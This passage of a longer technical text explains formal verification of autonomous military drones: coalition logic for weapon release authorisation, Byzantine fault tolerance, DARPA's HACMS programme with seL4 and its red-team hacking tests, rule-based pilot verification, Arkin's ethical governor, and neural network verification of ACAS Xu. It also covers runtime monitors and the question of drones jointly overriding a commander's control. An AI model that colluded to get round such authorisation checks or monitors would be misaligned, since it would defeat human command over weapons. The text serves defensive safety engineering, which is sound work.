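¬⟨⟨drones⟩⟩ ◇(release ∧ ¬authorised)

All the drones together cannot force a weapon release that the commander has not authorised.

The engineer only needs to check whether all eight drones together can force a release. If three of them could force one whatever everyone else did, all eight could too, because the three could follow their plan while the other five did anything. So if all eight cannot force a release, no smaller group can, and one check covers all 255 possible groups. To cover collusion between the drones and the enemy, the engineer adds the enemy's agents to the group being checked.

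However, "cannot force" is weaker than it sounds. Imagine a weapon with a lock. The commander's computer picks a digit from 0 to 9 at random, and at the same instant each of the eight drones sends a guess. If any guess matches, the weapon fires. The drones cannot force a release, because they can cover only eight of the ten digits, so the formula above is true. They will still succeed eight times out of ten. (Ten drones *could* force it, although no nine of them could.)

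A commander's inattention has the same effect as luck. If a weapon fires unless the commander vetoes it within ten seconds, the drones cannot force a release, because the commander can always veto. But the weapon will still fire if the commander is not paying attention during those ten seconds.

The stronger property is the familiar one:

□(release → authorised)

The stronger property rules out unauthorised release on every possible path, including those that depend on luck, a distracted commander or help from the enemy. Alur and colleagues make the same point about systems in general. For a rule to always hold, it is necessary but not sufficient that no component can break it alone. Engineers should therefore prove the stronger property for weapon release if they can.

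The new logic is more useful for the order to stop. "The drones always stop eventually" is the wrong specification, because the commander may want them to continue. What matters is that the commander *could* stop them at any time:

□⟨⟨commander⟩⟩ ◇stopped

Ordinary temporal logic can express that the drones might stop if everyone cooperated, but it cannot express that the commander can make them stop even if no one else cooperates. If one of the other players is a jammer, this second claim is false for a drone that stops only when it receives a signal. It is true for a drone whose permission expires, provided the drone obeys its timer, because the commander can stop it by doing nothing.

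Checking such a formula takes time proportional to the size of the model if every player can see the whole situation. Drones see only part of it, and Alur and colleagues show that no program can decide every case when players have incomplete information.

### Too many combinations

Even when each check is fast, the number of combinations multiplies with every added drone, as it did for the toy weapons. Engineers call this state explosion. Eight drones with ten states each have 10⁸ (100 million) combinations, which a computer can search, but twenty have 10²⁰.

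Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, measured how the number of states grows with the number of robots. Their simple robots move along separate tracks and must halt inside a goal area, using sensors that can be wrong by one position. Two robots had 201 states, thirty had about 10²⁷, and sixty had about 4 × 10⁵⁷. The checker still handled sixty robots in about 14 minutes because it processes states in large groups. With ninety robots, it had not finished building the model after an hour.

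They then avoided the problem by proving that, for robots of this type, it is enough to check as many robots as the property mentions. One property was that whenever one of two robots halts, it knows that the other is in the goal area. Checking this with two robots took less than a tenth of a second and determined whether the property holds for any number of robots.

This works because the robots are identical, and each either acts alone or moves in a step that all of them take together. Extra robots can copy one already in the model, so they add no behaviour that could change whether the property holds. But the same conditions mean that if one robot can reach a state, all of them can reach it together, so if one can fire, a thousand can fire at once. Enforcing the earlier limit of ten weapons firing at once requires robots that respond to one another individually, which this method excludes.

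Felli, Gianola and Montali (2020), in *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, handle a wider range of interactions. Their method starts from the forbidden situation and works backwards to check whether any number of agents could have reached it. In their example, a swarm of robots attacks a position defended by a robotic cannon, along two paths that each pass through a waypoint. The cannon blocks one waypoint with an electromagnetic pulse and fires at the other, and each blast is certain to hit at least one robot there. A lone attacker never gets through, but if two arrive at the same waypoint together, one might, because the blast may hit only the other.

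This defence would have passed a test with one robot and any analysis that treated attackers one at a time. The same danger applies to a commander's controls over friendly drones, because a safeguard that stops any one drone may fail against two.

Timing also limits what verification can guarantee. *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring* (Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues, 2017) proves that, for robots moving around a ring, a program can always decide whether an algorithm is safe if the robots move in step. If they move at independent times, no program can decide every case, though some classes of algorithm remain decidable. Drones with unreliable radios rarely move in step, so designers may need to choose a simpler form of coordination to make a proof possible.

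### How many faulty drones a group can tolerate

Proofs about identical robots assume that every robot follows its program. A hacked or broken drone may do anything, including telling one neighbour to attack and another to retreat. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows how many such members a group can contain and still agree on an order. In this problem messages arrive but some generals are traitors, whereas in the earlier two generals puzzle both generals are honest but messages go missing.

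Three generals cannot guarantee agreement if even one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 claims that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave them different orders. Because a lieutenant must obey a loyal commander, Lieutenant 1 has to attack in both cases. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat if the commander did tell Lieutenant 2 to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

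With a fourth general, the lieutenants can tell one another what they heard and follow the majority. If one lieutenant lies, the other two each still have two true reports against one false one. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants end up with the same three reports and so reach the same decision. In general, a group with f arbitrarily faulty members needs at least

3f + 1

members to guarantee agreement. Two faulty members require seven and three require ten, so eight drones can tolerate two. Counting the commander as a ninth member makes no difference. The procedure is also talkative: with eight members and up to two traitors, a single order takes 7 + 42 + 210 = 259 messages. All of them have to arrive, which an enemy with a jammer can prevent.

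Sahoo's scenario had three deceived drones, one more than the limit. They would probably not have prevented agreement, though, because they were mistaken rather than treacherous. Each would have sent the same false report to every other drone, and the other five could have outvoted them. If the enemy had deceived five, all eight drones would have agreed on a target that did not exist. The rule guarantees that the loyal drones reach the same decision, but not that their information is true.

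Lamport and colleagues show that unforgeable signatures remove the limit, so loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are. Lieutenant 2 can no longer invent an order to retreat, because it would lack the commander's signature, and two contradictory orders signed by the commander would prove that the commander is a traitor.

For weapons, signatures are more useful for preventing unauthorised firing than for helping the drones agree. If each weapon fires only on an authorisation that the commander has signed for that target and that moment, the drones cannot forge one, even if all eight act together. They can still delay the commander's orders or mislead the commander into signing. This protection also depends on keeping the signing key secret and on the code that checks the signature. That code would be the same on every drone, so a single flaw could affect all eight.

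## Proved software in flight: DARPA's unmanned helicopter

If a thousand drones check the commander's signature with the same code, one proof that the code works covers them all. In the 2010s DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) funded proofs about the software of real aircraft, including how that software handles orders. The programme rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. Professional hackers had broken into both aircraft before the work began. Afterwards they could not take control of either, even when DARPA let them start from inside the mission computer.

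DARPA's *high assurance cyber military systems* set the goal of software that is "functionally correct" and has the right safety and security properties. The researchers achieved this for only a small part of each aircraft's software, which they chose to protect the rest.

### The quadcopter

The quadcopter was a commercial model with no security at all. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, describe how researchers replaced its software in the first of three 18-month phases. They rewrote much of the flight control and radio code in Ivory, a deliberately limited programming language that prevents programs from reading or writing the wrong memory. The result had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code and almost all of the original functions. The researchers then proved three properties:

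- The software is free of memory errors, which are a common way for intruders to get in.
- The quadcopter discards any message that is malformed or does not come from an authorised sender.
- If a valid message reaches the quadcopter, the motor controller eventually acts on it.

The third property has the form

□(valid message arrives → ◇ motor controller acts on it)

The "eventually" (◇) in the formula sets no deadline, so a quadcopter that obeyed a stop order an hour late would still satisfy it. The specification for a weapon would need a time limit, and engineers would have to prove that all the programs between the radio and the trigger together meet that limit. The formula also covers only messages that arrive, and Fisher and colleagues note that jamming can block them.

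### The seL4 kernel

Manufacturers can rarely replace all of an aircraft's software, so in the second phase the researchers added unverified software to the quadcopter. They gave it a second computer for its mission, which ran a camera program under Linux, an ordinary operating system. A small verified program called seL4 isolated the camera software from everything else. The flight computer ran a different verified operating system, eChronos, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*.

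seL4 is a microkernel. The kernel is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the machine, and a microkernel keeps that part as small as possible. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code in the language C. It was the first operating system kernel that anyone had proved correct down to its source code, according to Heiser, Klein and Andronick (2020), in *seL4 in Australia*.

"Correct" has an exact meaning here. The specification describes what each kernel operation may do, and leaves out how the code does it. The theorem is

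behaviours of the code ⊆ behaviours the specification allows

where ⊆ means "are all among".

To see how such a proof works, suppose the toy weapon's specification allows "trigger" to start firing only if the weapon is armed and authorised. The code might store those two facts as bits in memory and need several instructions to test them. The proof first defines which patterns of bits match which states of the specification. It then shows that the code starts in a matching state, and that whatever the code does from a matching state, the specification allows a step that ends in a matching state too. By induction, the code never does anything the specification forbids. If the specification has been proved to obey a rule about what the weapon must always or never do, the code obeys that rule too.

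This proof rules out whole classes of defects, because a kernel that crashed or overwrote the wrong memory would violate its specification. It does not rule out mistakes in the specification itself, which the code would carry out. The seL4 team also proved, for one family of processors, that the compiled program does the same as the C code, so a faulty compiler cannot undo the guarantee there. Verification did not make the kernel slow. According to Fisher and colleagues, seL4 passes a message between two programs in 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 for one unverified kernel.

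### How separation protects the flight controls

Each component running on seL4 holds a set of permissions, such as permission to send messages to another component or to read a particular block of memory. In *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe the team's proofs that a component can never gain more authority than the system's access policy gives it, and that it cannot change data or read another component's data unless the policy allows it. These limits hold even if an intruder has replaced the component's code.

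On the quadcopter's mission computer, the radio, the Linux system and the connection to the flight computer are each linked to a cryptography component, which checks incoming orders. Every path from the radio or the camera to the flight computer passes through that component. An intruder who has taken over Linux can therefore send messages to the cryptography component but has no direct access to the flight controls. The safety of the aircraft depends on that one component, which engineers can check much more easily than the whole of Linux.

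The other software on the helicopter varied in quality. The programs for communications, cryptography and mission management were written in Ivory, a language that prevents memory errors but not mistakes in logic. The network code was ordinary C. An intruder there could alter messages but could not forge an order, because the messages were encrypted. Altering an order would still stop it from getting through, so the intruder might be able to cut the link from inside the aircraft. The designers expected the camera's Linux system to have weaknesses. At worst, it could send false data to the mission manager, which therefore had to check what it received.

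### The red-team tests

DARPA hired a red team of professional hackers to attack the vehicles before the work began and after each phase. The quadcopter faced an open challenge a few years later.

| Test | Access | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rebuild | Six weeks with the vehicles, source code and documents | Find weaknesses | Serious ones in every vehicle. The team took over the quadcopter in flight and could have crashed or diverted the helicopter |
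| After phase 1 | Six weeks with source code and documents | Disrupt the quadcopter by radio | No success |
| After phase 2 | The same, plus full control of the Linux system on board | Break in from outside, or get from Linux to the rest of the aircraft | No success. The team destroyed the camera software in flight, and the quadcopter flew on |
| Helicopter flight, February 2017 | Malicious software in the camera and from a maintenance worker | Interfere with the flight | Some subsystems compromised, flight unaffected |
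| DEF CON hacker convention, 2021 | Open challenge to those attending | Take over the quadcopter | No success, according to seL4's developers |

The first test makes the others more convincing because it shows that these hackers could break into an unprotected aircraft in six weeks. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the proofs, because the original quadcopter accepted orders from strangers, and ordinary authentication without any proof might have prevented the first takeover. The test after phase 2 is better evidence for seL4, since the hackers started inside the mission computer and the main barrier was the separation that the seL4 team had proved.

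Six weeks of failed attempts to break in do not prove that nobody can, and the main accounts come from people who managed the programme or built seL4. Klein and colleagues see the tests as a way to find assumptions the researchers missed. This is a sensible use because a proof cannot detect a false assumption.

For the 2017 flight, the researchers also gave the helicopter a geofence, a runtime monitor that overrides the other software if the aircraft starts to leave a set area. They proved the geofence code was correct, and seL4 protected it from tampering. A safety pilot was on board but never touched the controls.

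### What the proof takes for granted

HACMS assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers had no physical access to the aircraft, although the last tests included a malicious maintenance worker. The seL4 proof has further assumptions, which are listed in the table. They come from Klein and colleagues and from an October 2019 list in *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy*, a presentation on seL4. The team was still working on several of these assumptions at that time.

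| Area | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Processor | The chip behaves like its mathematical model, which simplifies its caches and the unit that controls access to memory |
| Start-up | The kernel's own start-up code works. The program that then sets up the components also works; the team proved this for a precise model of that program but not for its code |
| Configuration | The design gives each component the right permissions. Software tools can prove that the tens of thousands of individual settings match the design, but not that the design is right |
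| Timing | No component learns secrets from how long operations take |
| Cryptography | The code is correct and nobody can guess the key |

Start-up matters because the program that sets up the components can access all available memory while it runs. If it gave the camera a permission meant for the cryptography component, seL4 would enforce the permissions as set, including the mistaken one.

Researchers can sometimes prove an assumption. Fisher and colleagues list one such proof, about a widely used method for checking that a message comes from someone who holds a secret key. The program had 407 lines of code, and the proof had 14,400 lines. A drone that checks signed orders would need a similar proof for its own method.

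The history of CompCert, a C compiler that its developers proved correct, suggests that the remaining faults will be in the parts a proof assumes are correct. In 2011, researchers testing C compilers with random programs reported 325 bugs, including some in CompCert. CompCert's bugs were in an unverified part of the compiler and in its model of the hardware, both of which the proof had assumed were correct. After six years of computing time, the researchers had found no case where the verified middle of the compiler produced wrong code, although every other compiler they tested had bugs in that part.

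Drones in a fleet that run the same proved software share the proof's assumptions as well as its guarantee. If the proof's model of the processor is wrong in a way that invalidates the guarantee, the guarantee fails for all thousand drones.

### An attack drone with the same layout

Suppose engineers built an attack drone like the HACMS aircraft. Target recognition and planning run on Linux, and a small proved component controls the only path to the weapon. It releases the weapon only if it has the commander's signed, unexpired authorisation for that target. If the assumptions hold, an intruder in the planning software could request a release but could not cause one. The design would guarantee

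□(release → authorised)

even if every planner in the fleet worked against the commander.

This design would leave the camera as a serious weakness. On the HACMS aircraft, the designers could treat the camera as untrusted because flight did not depend on it. An autonomous weapon's camera largely determines what the weapon attacks. If it labels a bus as the authorised missile launcher, the proved component finds a valid signature and releases the weapon. Separating the camera from other components does not help, because the weapon needs the camera's information to attack anything. Proofs about an aircraft's decisions, given the information it has, need other methods.

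Misread orders get through the same way. If the orchestrator misinterprets the commander and sends a valid order to attack the wrong truck, the drone has no basis for rejecting it. The third quadcopter proof guarantees that the aircraft will act on such a message.

The proofs do little about a lost link, since HACMS did not cover jamming. A geofence helps because it works without contact. It would probably have kept the Fire Scout out of Washington's restricted airspace, as long as the helicopter had an accurate position. It would not have fixed the lost-link routine, which apparently failed because of a logic error. Such an error, like the Patriot's rounding error, can exist in a program with no memory errors, so engineers would have to specify that routine and prove it correct separately.

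Separation only partly protects against coalitions. It can stop one hacked component from taking over a drone, which makes it harder for an enemy to compromise drones one by one. But it doesn't prevent eight drones that haven't been hacked from all reporting the same truck.

HACMS therefore fully prevents only one of the four failures, software defects, and only in the parts that researchers have proved. It also stops intruders who get into the unproved parts from reaching the controls, which is valuable for a force whose drones all run the same code.

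### What proofs cost before AI

The seL4 kernel took two person-years to design and write, according to the team's estimates, which Fisher and colleagues quote. Proving it correct took 11 more, and the team spent another nine on methods and tools. The proof has about 480,000 lines, or 48 for every line of code.

Proving the F-35's 20 million lines of code would take 22,000 person-years, at 11 person-years per 10,000 lines. A 2006 study estimated that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods, so each would have had to work on the proof for more than four years. The actual effort would probably be greater, because large programs have more interacting parts.

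HACMS avoided this cost by proving a small amount of code and using it many times. Boeing's engineers, who were not specialists in proof, did most of the work on the helicopter. They first ran its existing mission software unchanged on seL4, then split it into separate compartments, and finally rewrote the most critical ones. Klein and colleagues say that engineers can now build such systems for less than traditional testing would cost. That is plausible when somebody else has already paid for the kernel, but it would not apply to a new component with no existing proof.

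The programme also studied how to use its tools on networked weapon systems, satellites and small ground robots. According to Fisher in *Formal Methods at Scale*, the programme's success led Congress to order the Pentagon to study such methods.

### What AI has changed

In September 2026 Anthropic, an AI company, published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of AI agents wrote its 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, with some direction from a researcher. In 2024 mathematicians had begun a multi-year project to do the same, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). The seL4 team needed 11 person-years for a proof less than a twentieth as long.

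Line counts exaggerate the difference, since AI agents can write needlessly long proofs. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second attempt in which 1,000 agents wrote a proof one-seventh as long in 28.7 hours. They started with 47 proved results from the first attempt and a list of 59 intermediate steps. Even with that head start, the result suggests that the labour of writing proofs is no longer the obstacle it was for the seL4 team.

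It is less clear how far this applies to weapon software. The agents had a published proof to follow, so the theorem was already known to be true. A new flight program has no such proof, and a bug may make the property false, in which case someone has to fix the code and start again. But proofs about software tend to be more long and repetitive than deep, which should suit a thousand agents working in parallel. If proofs took little work to produce, updates would also be easier, because every change to a proved program can break its proof.

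With a proof checker, it hardly matters whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, but somebody still has to check what was proved. This is easy for Fermat's theorem, whose statement takes four lines of Lean. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) used AI agents to compare parts of the proof with the published mathematics. The final statement was the standard one, but some intermediate results were narrower than the published versions or used different definitions. This does no harm in mathematics as long as the final theorem follows. But an engineer who reused an intermediate result from a weapon's proof elsewhere could miss a condition that makes the result useless there.

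A kernel's correctness can't be stated in four lines. Fisher and colleagues think seL4 took so much more work than CompCert partly because its specification is so long. A specification for a weapon would be longer still if it had to cover targets, permissions, revocations and lost links. AI could draft it, but if the same model writes both the specification and the code, it may make the same mistake in each, and the proof will still succeed.

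## Proofs about what an aircraft decides: a rule-based pilot and a neural network

DARPA's researchers proved that a valid order reaches an aircraft's motors, and they ran much of the software on a verified kernel. Their proofs did not cover how an unmanned aircraft decides what to do. Other researchers have proved properties of decision-making software, both programs made of written rules and neural networks, which consist of thousands or millions of numbers set by training. Both kinds of proof start from the information the software receives, which can be false in a weapon's case.

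### A pilot made of beliefs, goals and plans

Human pilots have to know the Rules of the Air, such as the rule that two aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right. Webster and colleagues checked whether a program flying a pilotless aircraft would obey the British version of these rules. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports that the program met the requirements they checked, and compares this to checking that a human pilot obeys the rules.

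Engineers call this kind of program a belief-desire-intention agent. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes how it works. (This is Michael Fisher, not the Fisher who wrote about HACMS.) The program's beliefs are a list of things it treats as true, such as that an aircraft is ahead. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is pursuing now. Each plan sets out what to do when the program has certain beliefs and goals. A separate control system moves the rudder and throttle. The reasons for each choice are explicit, so an investigator can read them after an accident.

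Webster and colleagues used a model checker that runs the agent's actual program rather than a simplified model that might misrepresent it. As Dennis and colleagues describe the procedure, engineers first work out from the code what information can arrive from the sensors. The checker then tries every possible combination of that information, however unlikely, and follows every path the program could take. This is slow because ten yes-or-no inputs give 1,024 combinations at each decision, and twenty give over a million.

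The method is good at finding timing faults. For example, a drone's attack plan might have two steps, aim and fire, with a check for civilians only before it aims. The checker also tries every input between the two steps, and finds the path "no civilians, aim, civilians arrive, fire". The repair is to check again before firing.

Dennis and colleagues make verification manageable by changing what they prove. The obvious safety property is that nothing bad ever happens:

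□¬bad

They prove instead that the agent never believes that something bad is happening, where B stands for "the agent believes":

□B¬bad

They argue that the most important thing is that the agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe. They do not try to prove what will happen in the real world, since that would require many assumptions that users of the proof might never see. Limiting the proof to the agent's choices also suits the comparison with a human pilot, who can only act on the information available.

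The same method can check ethical priorities. An aircraft's rules for engine failure might rank hitting people as worse than hitting animals, and hitting animals as worse than damaging property. The specification would be that the aircraft never heads for a field of cows while it believes an empty field is within reach. A model checker can test this against every combination of beliefs about the available fields.

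Webster and colleagues checked only a subset of the Rules of the Air, so their results do not show that the aircraft obeys all of them. The rules run to some 15,000 words, and *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) notes that some passages have several possible interpretations, so someone had to choose one before writing the formula. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) calls such checks necessary but not sufficient for confidence in an autonomous aircraft.

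Trying every combination of inputs also produces false alarms. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021) describes a rule-based cockpit assistant that must not switch sensors until one is faulty and the pilot agrees. The researchers proved that the assistant follows this rule, although they concede that their formula did not perfectly match the original requirement. For the proof, they told the model checker how the aircraft behaves, including how throttle affects altitude. Without that information, the checker produced counterexamples in which the aircraft stayed on the ground at full throttle, or a faulty sensor recovered before the assistant had diagnosed it.

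Excluding the case where an aircraft stays on the ground at full throttle is reasonable, because a healthy aircraft doesn't do that. But sensors do fail and recover, and an engineer who excludes those faults to get rid of false alarms may also exclude the conditions that lead to the next accident. The friend-or-foe equipment on the USS Gettysburg, for example, failed intermittently before the ship shot down a friendly jet.

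### Arkin's ethical governor

In 2009 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, and two colleagues described a prototype, partly funded by the US Army, of an "ethical governor" for armed robots. It is named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out, and it can block the attack.

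The governor stores its rules as logical formulas. Rules from the laws of war stay in permanent memory, and changing them requires permission from two people. Commanders load the rules of engagement for each mission. The governor allows an attack only if it breaks no prohibition and at least one rule requires it. It then searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that destroys the target with the least harm to anyone else.

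Arkin's team demonstrated the governor in a simulator. In one mission, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a point where releasing a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The prototype's table allowed low collateral damage for targets with the convoy's priority, which was 2 on a scale of 5. The figures for weapons and acceptable harm were all hypothetical.

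The governor checks each attack during the mission, while Dennis and colleagues check the program before the aircraft flies. An engineer could do both, because a model checker can examine a governor's rules as easily as a pilot's. The check might reveal that no rule protects a hospital when the target is moving, a gap that two successful simulations could miss.

Arkin's team acknowledged that the design rests on a major assumption, that the robot can accurately identify targets and estimate how uncertain those identifications are. If the drone's camera had missed the taxi, the governor would have counted no civilian deaths. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Defense Department intended to use the design.

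### A proved rule and an unlawful attack

Suppose that a drone's program must obey the rule "attack only what you believe to be a lawful target":

□(attack(x) → B lawful(x))

The program adds the belief "x is lawful" only if its sensors report that x is a missile launcher, that no civilians are near it, and that its crew has not surrendered. These three reports have eight combinations, and only one permits an attack. The model checker tries all eight in every order and finds no violation, which proves the rule.

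The drone then flies over a bus with a long metal luggage box on its roof:

| Step | In the program | On the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reports | Launcher, no civilians nearby, no surrender | A bus carrying 30 people |
| Belief | The target is lawful | The target is unlawful |
| Decision | Attack | The drone attacks 30 civilians |

The program obeyed the rule throughout. To prove that the drone attacks only lawful targets, an engineer would also need

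□(B lawful(x) → lawful(x))

which means that whatever the drone believes to be lawful really is. The two formulas together imply □(attack(x) → lawful(x)). But the added formula is about the camera and the world, and searching through the program cannot establish it.

Even with a good camera, the added formula can fail often if launchers are rare, as enemy missiles were for the Patriot crews. Suppose the drone sees 50 launchers and 4,950 civilian vehicles. If it recognises 98 percent of the launchers and mistakes 1 percent of the civilian vehicles for launchers, about half of its attacks will hit civilian vehicles, even though the proved rule holds in every attack.

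The proof still has some value, because it rules out an attack on anything the drone has identified as a bus. The law may also excuse a soldier who makes an honest and reasonable mistake. But a soldier who had hit two or three buses would probably start to doubt what he was seeing, while the drone will start treating its identifications as unreliable only if someone has written a plan for that.

### ACAS Xu and its 45 networks

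The bus was a failure of perception, which in modern drones is usually the job of a neural network. The best-known proofs about neural networks concern one used in ACAS Xu, a system that advises uncrewed aircraft how to avoid collisions. Instead of images, it receives the distance to another aircraft, called the intruder, and the angles and speeds of both. It gives one of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3.

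Its designers originally stored the advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which might be too much for certified aircraft computers. As an experiment, they trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes, one for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft are at the same height (nine values). Each network scores every possible piece of advice, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

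Compressing the table into a network made the system harder to trust, because engineers can inspect every entry in a table, but a network also produces answers for all the inputs between those entries. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) points out that such tests cannot rule out a bad answer between the tested points.

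### How to prove something about a neural network

A network of this type is made of simple units. Each one adds up its inputs, multiplied by fixed weights, and outputs the result if it is positive or zero if it is not. Here is a toy network with one input, x, and two such units:

a = max(0, x − 2)

b = max(0, 3 − x)

y = a + b

The claim to prove is that the output y is never below 1. There are infinitely many values of x, but only four combinations of units being on (positive) or off (zero):

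| a | b | When | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | x is between 2 and 3 | Exactly 1 |
| On | Off | x is 3 or more | x − 2, so at least 1 |
| Off | On | x is 2 or less | 3 − x, so at least 1 |
| Off | Off | Never | |

Within each case the network is just a straight line, which makes the claim easy to check. That settles it for every possible input.

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Katz and colleagues found a way to avoid nearly all of them:

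1. Write down the network's equations along with the opposite of the claim, so that any solution is a counterexample.
2. Look for a solution with the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear equations, while temporarily ignoring the rule that turns negative values into zero.
3. Repair the units that break this rule, one at a time.
4. If the same unit has needed repair five times, split the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off.
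5. Use each split to narrow the range of values the other units can take, which often settles whether they are on or off.

If every case ends in a contradiction, there is no counterexample and the claim is proved. After the program had split on about a tenth of the units, the rest were often settled.

### One property of ACAS Xu in numbers

One of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues tested is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. In numbers, the situation is:

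- The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away (about 460 to 550 metres).
- It is within 0.06 radians, or 3.4 degrees, of straight ahead.
- Its heading relative to the aircraft's own is at least 3.10 radians, where 3.14 is exactly opposite.
- The aircraft is flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

The property is that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score. It held on all 42 networks to which it applied. The proofs took just under eight hours in total and needed about 1,240 splits per network.

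This proof covers little. Headings run from −3.14 to 3.14 radians, so "at least 3.10" includes intruders angled slightly to one side but excludes the mirror-image case, where headings are just above −3.14. Two aircraft closing at 1,940 feet per second from 1,800 feet apart will meet in less than a second if they are at the same height. In that time, a strong turn moves the aircraft about seven metres sideways. The proof rules out an absurd instruction, but it does not show that the aircraft will miss each other. Katz and colleagues left that question to later work.

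Their other results were mixed. They checked whether the network would always advise "weak left" or "clear of conflict" when its previous advice was "weak left" and the intruder was well above or below. The solver found a counterexample, confirming a discrepancy that had also appeared in simulations, and the designers planned to retrain the network. The solver ran out of time before determining whether the network ever advises a strong turn when the height difference is large.

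A third property failed on 35 networks. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is distant and much slower. The researchers later decided that the failures were acceptable because the networks tended strongly to repeat their previous advice. They may well be right, but they changed their minds about the specification after seeing the results.

The solver also used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Rounding errors can matter in practice, as they did in the Patriot's clock. Katz and colleagues kept the errors small but could not guarantee that the solver's answers were correct.

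### What verifiers can handle in 2026

ACAS Xu is now an easy test for verification programs. Researchers compare these programs in an annual competition, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Three programs solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved that the required property held in 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47.

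The competition also included much larger networks that classify images:

| Network | Parameters | Problems | Best undisputed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 proved, 47 counterexamples |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 proved |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | None proved, 36 counterexamples |
| Small photographs, 200 categories | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 proved, 39 counterexamples |
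| VGGNet-16, a large photograph classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 proved |

A network's number of parameters doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to verify. Programs proved every property of the largest network but did poorly on the vision transformers, which use the same basic design as modern language models. The vision transformers had only two or three layers and classified about 60 percent of images correctly. The language models in an orchestrator usually have billions of parameters, far more than any network in the competition.

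The verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample; the winner did so once. One program reported proving all 200 vision transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. The problem set excluded cases with known counterexamples, so a program that wrongly answered "proved" every time would be hard to catch. The organisers hope eventually to require each verifier to produce a proof that another program can check, as proof assistants already do.

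Two researchers built the second-placed program, Vibecheck, in two months by having Anthropic's Claude write the code. Vibecheck gave no wrong answers in the main part of the competition. This suggests that AI will help make verifiers faster and more capable.

### Why "this is a civilian" is not a region of pixels

The ACAS Xu property is easy to write because the network's inputs are distances, angles and speeds. A head-on approach can be defined as a range of values for each, and engineers can debate whether those ranges are right. An image classifier's inputs are pixel brightness values, and nobody can write down which combinations show a civilian.

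Most image properties in the competition avoid this problem by starting from a photograph that somebody has already labelled. The verifier then tries to prove that the label stays the same when every pixel changes by no more than a small amount, ε:

if every pixel of x′ is within ε of the same pixel of x, then label(x′) = label(x)

This is useful against an enemy who makes tiny changes to an image to fool the classifier. But it concerns only pictures almost identical to x, and it requires the label to stay the same, not to be correct, so a network that labels every picture "launcher" satisfies it.

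How much an image's pixels change is also a poor measure of how much its meaning changes. If a woman in a striped coat takes one step to the left, thousands of pixels change a great deal, but she is still a civilian. If the man beside her swaps his crutch for a rifle, far fewer pixels change, but he may have become a lawful target. A region drawn around a picture of either person will include images that should be classified differently or leave out images that should be classified the same way.

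One of the competition's tests defines its input region by moving the camera instead of altering each pixel separately. The best programs proved 93 of its 100 properties and found counterexamples to six more. But the camera movements were only about a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a drone flying at 50 metres per second covers in a fifth of a microsecond.

Another approach is to put an image generator in front of the network. In one test, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a vehicle at that distance. The verifier checks that the network's estimate of the distance is close to the one the generator received. The property is about distances again, so an engineer can write it down. However, the proof covers only pictures the generator can draw, so if it cannot draw a vehicle under a camouflage net, the proof does not apply to one.

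The problem is worse for weapons because a picture often does not show whether someone is a lawful target. A farmer with a rifle can look identical to a fighter with one. An exact specification of "civilian" in pixels would be a perfect civilian detector, and anyone who had one could install it in the drone.

### A verified monitor around an unverified controller

Engineers who cannot verify a neural network usually put a runtime monitor around it, like the geofence on DARPA's helicopter. The monitor can be a few hundred lines of ordinary code, which engineers know how to prove correct.

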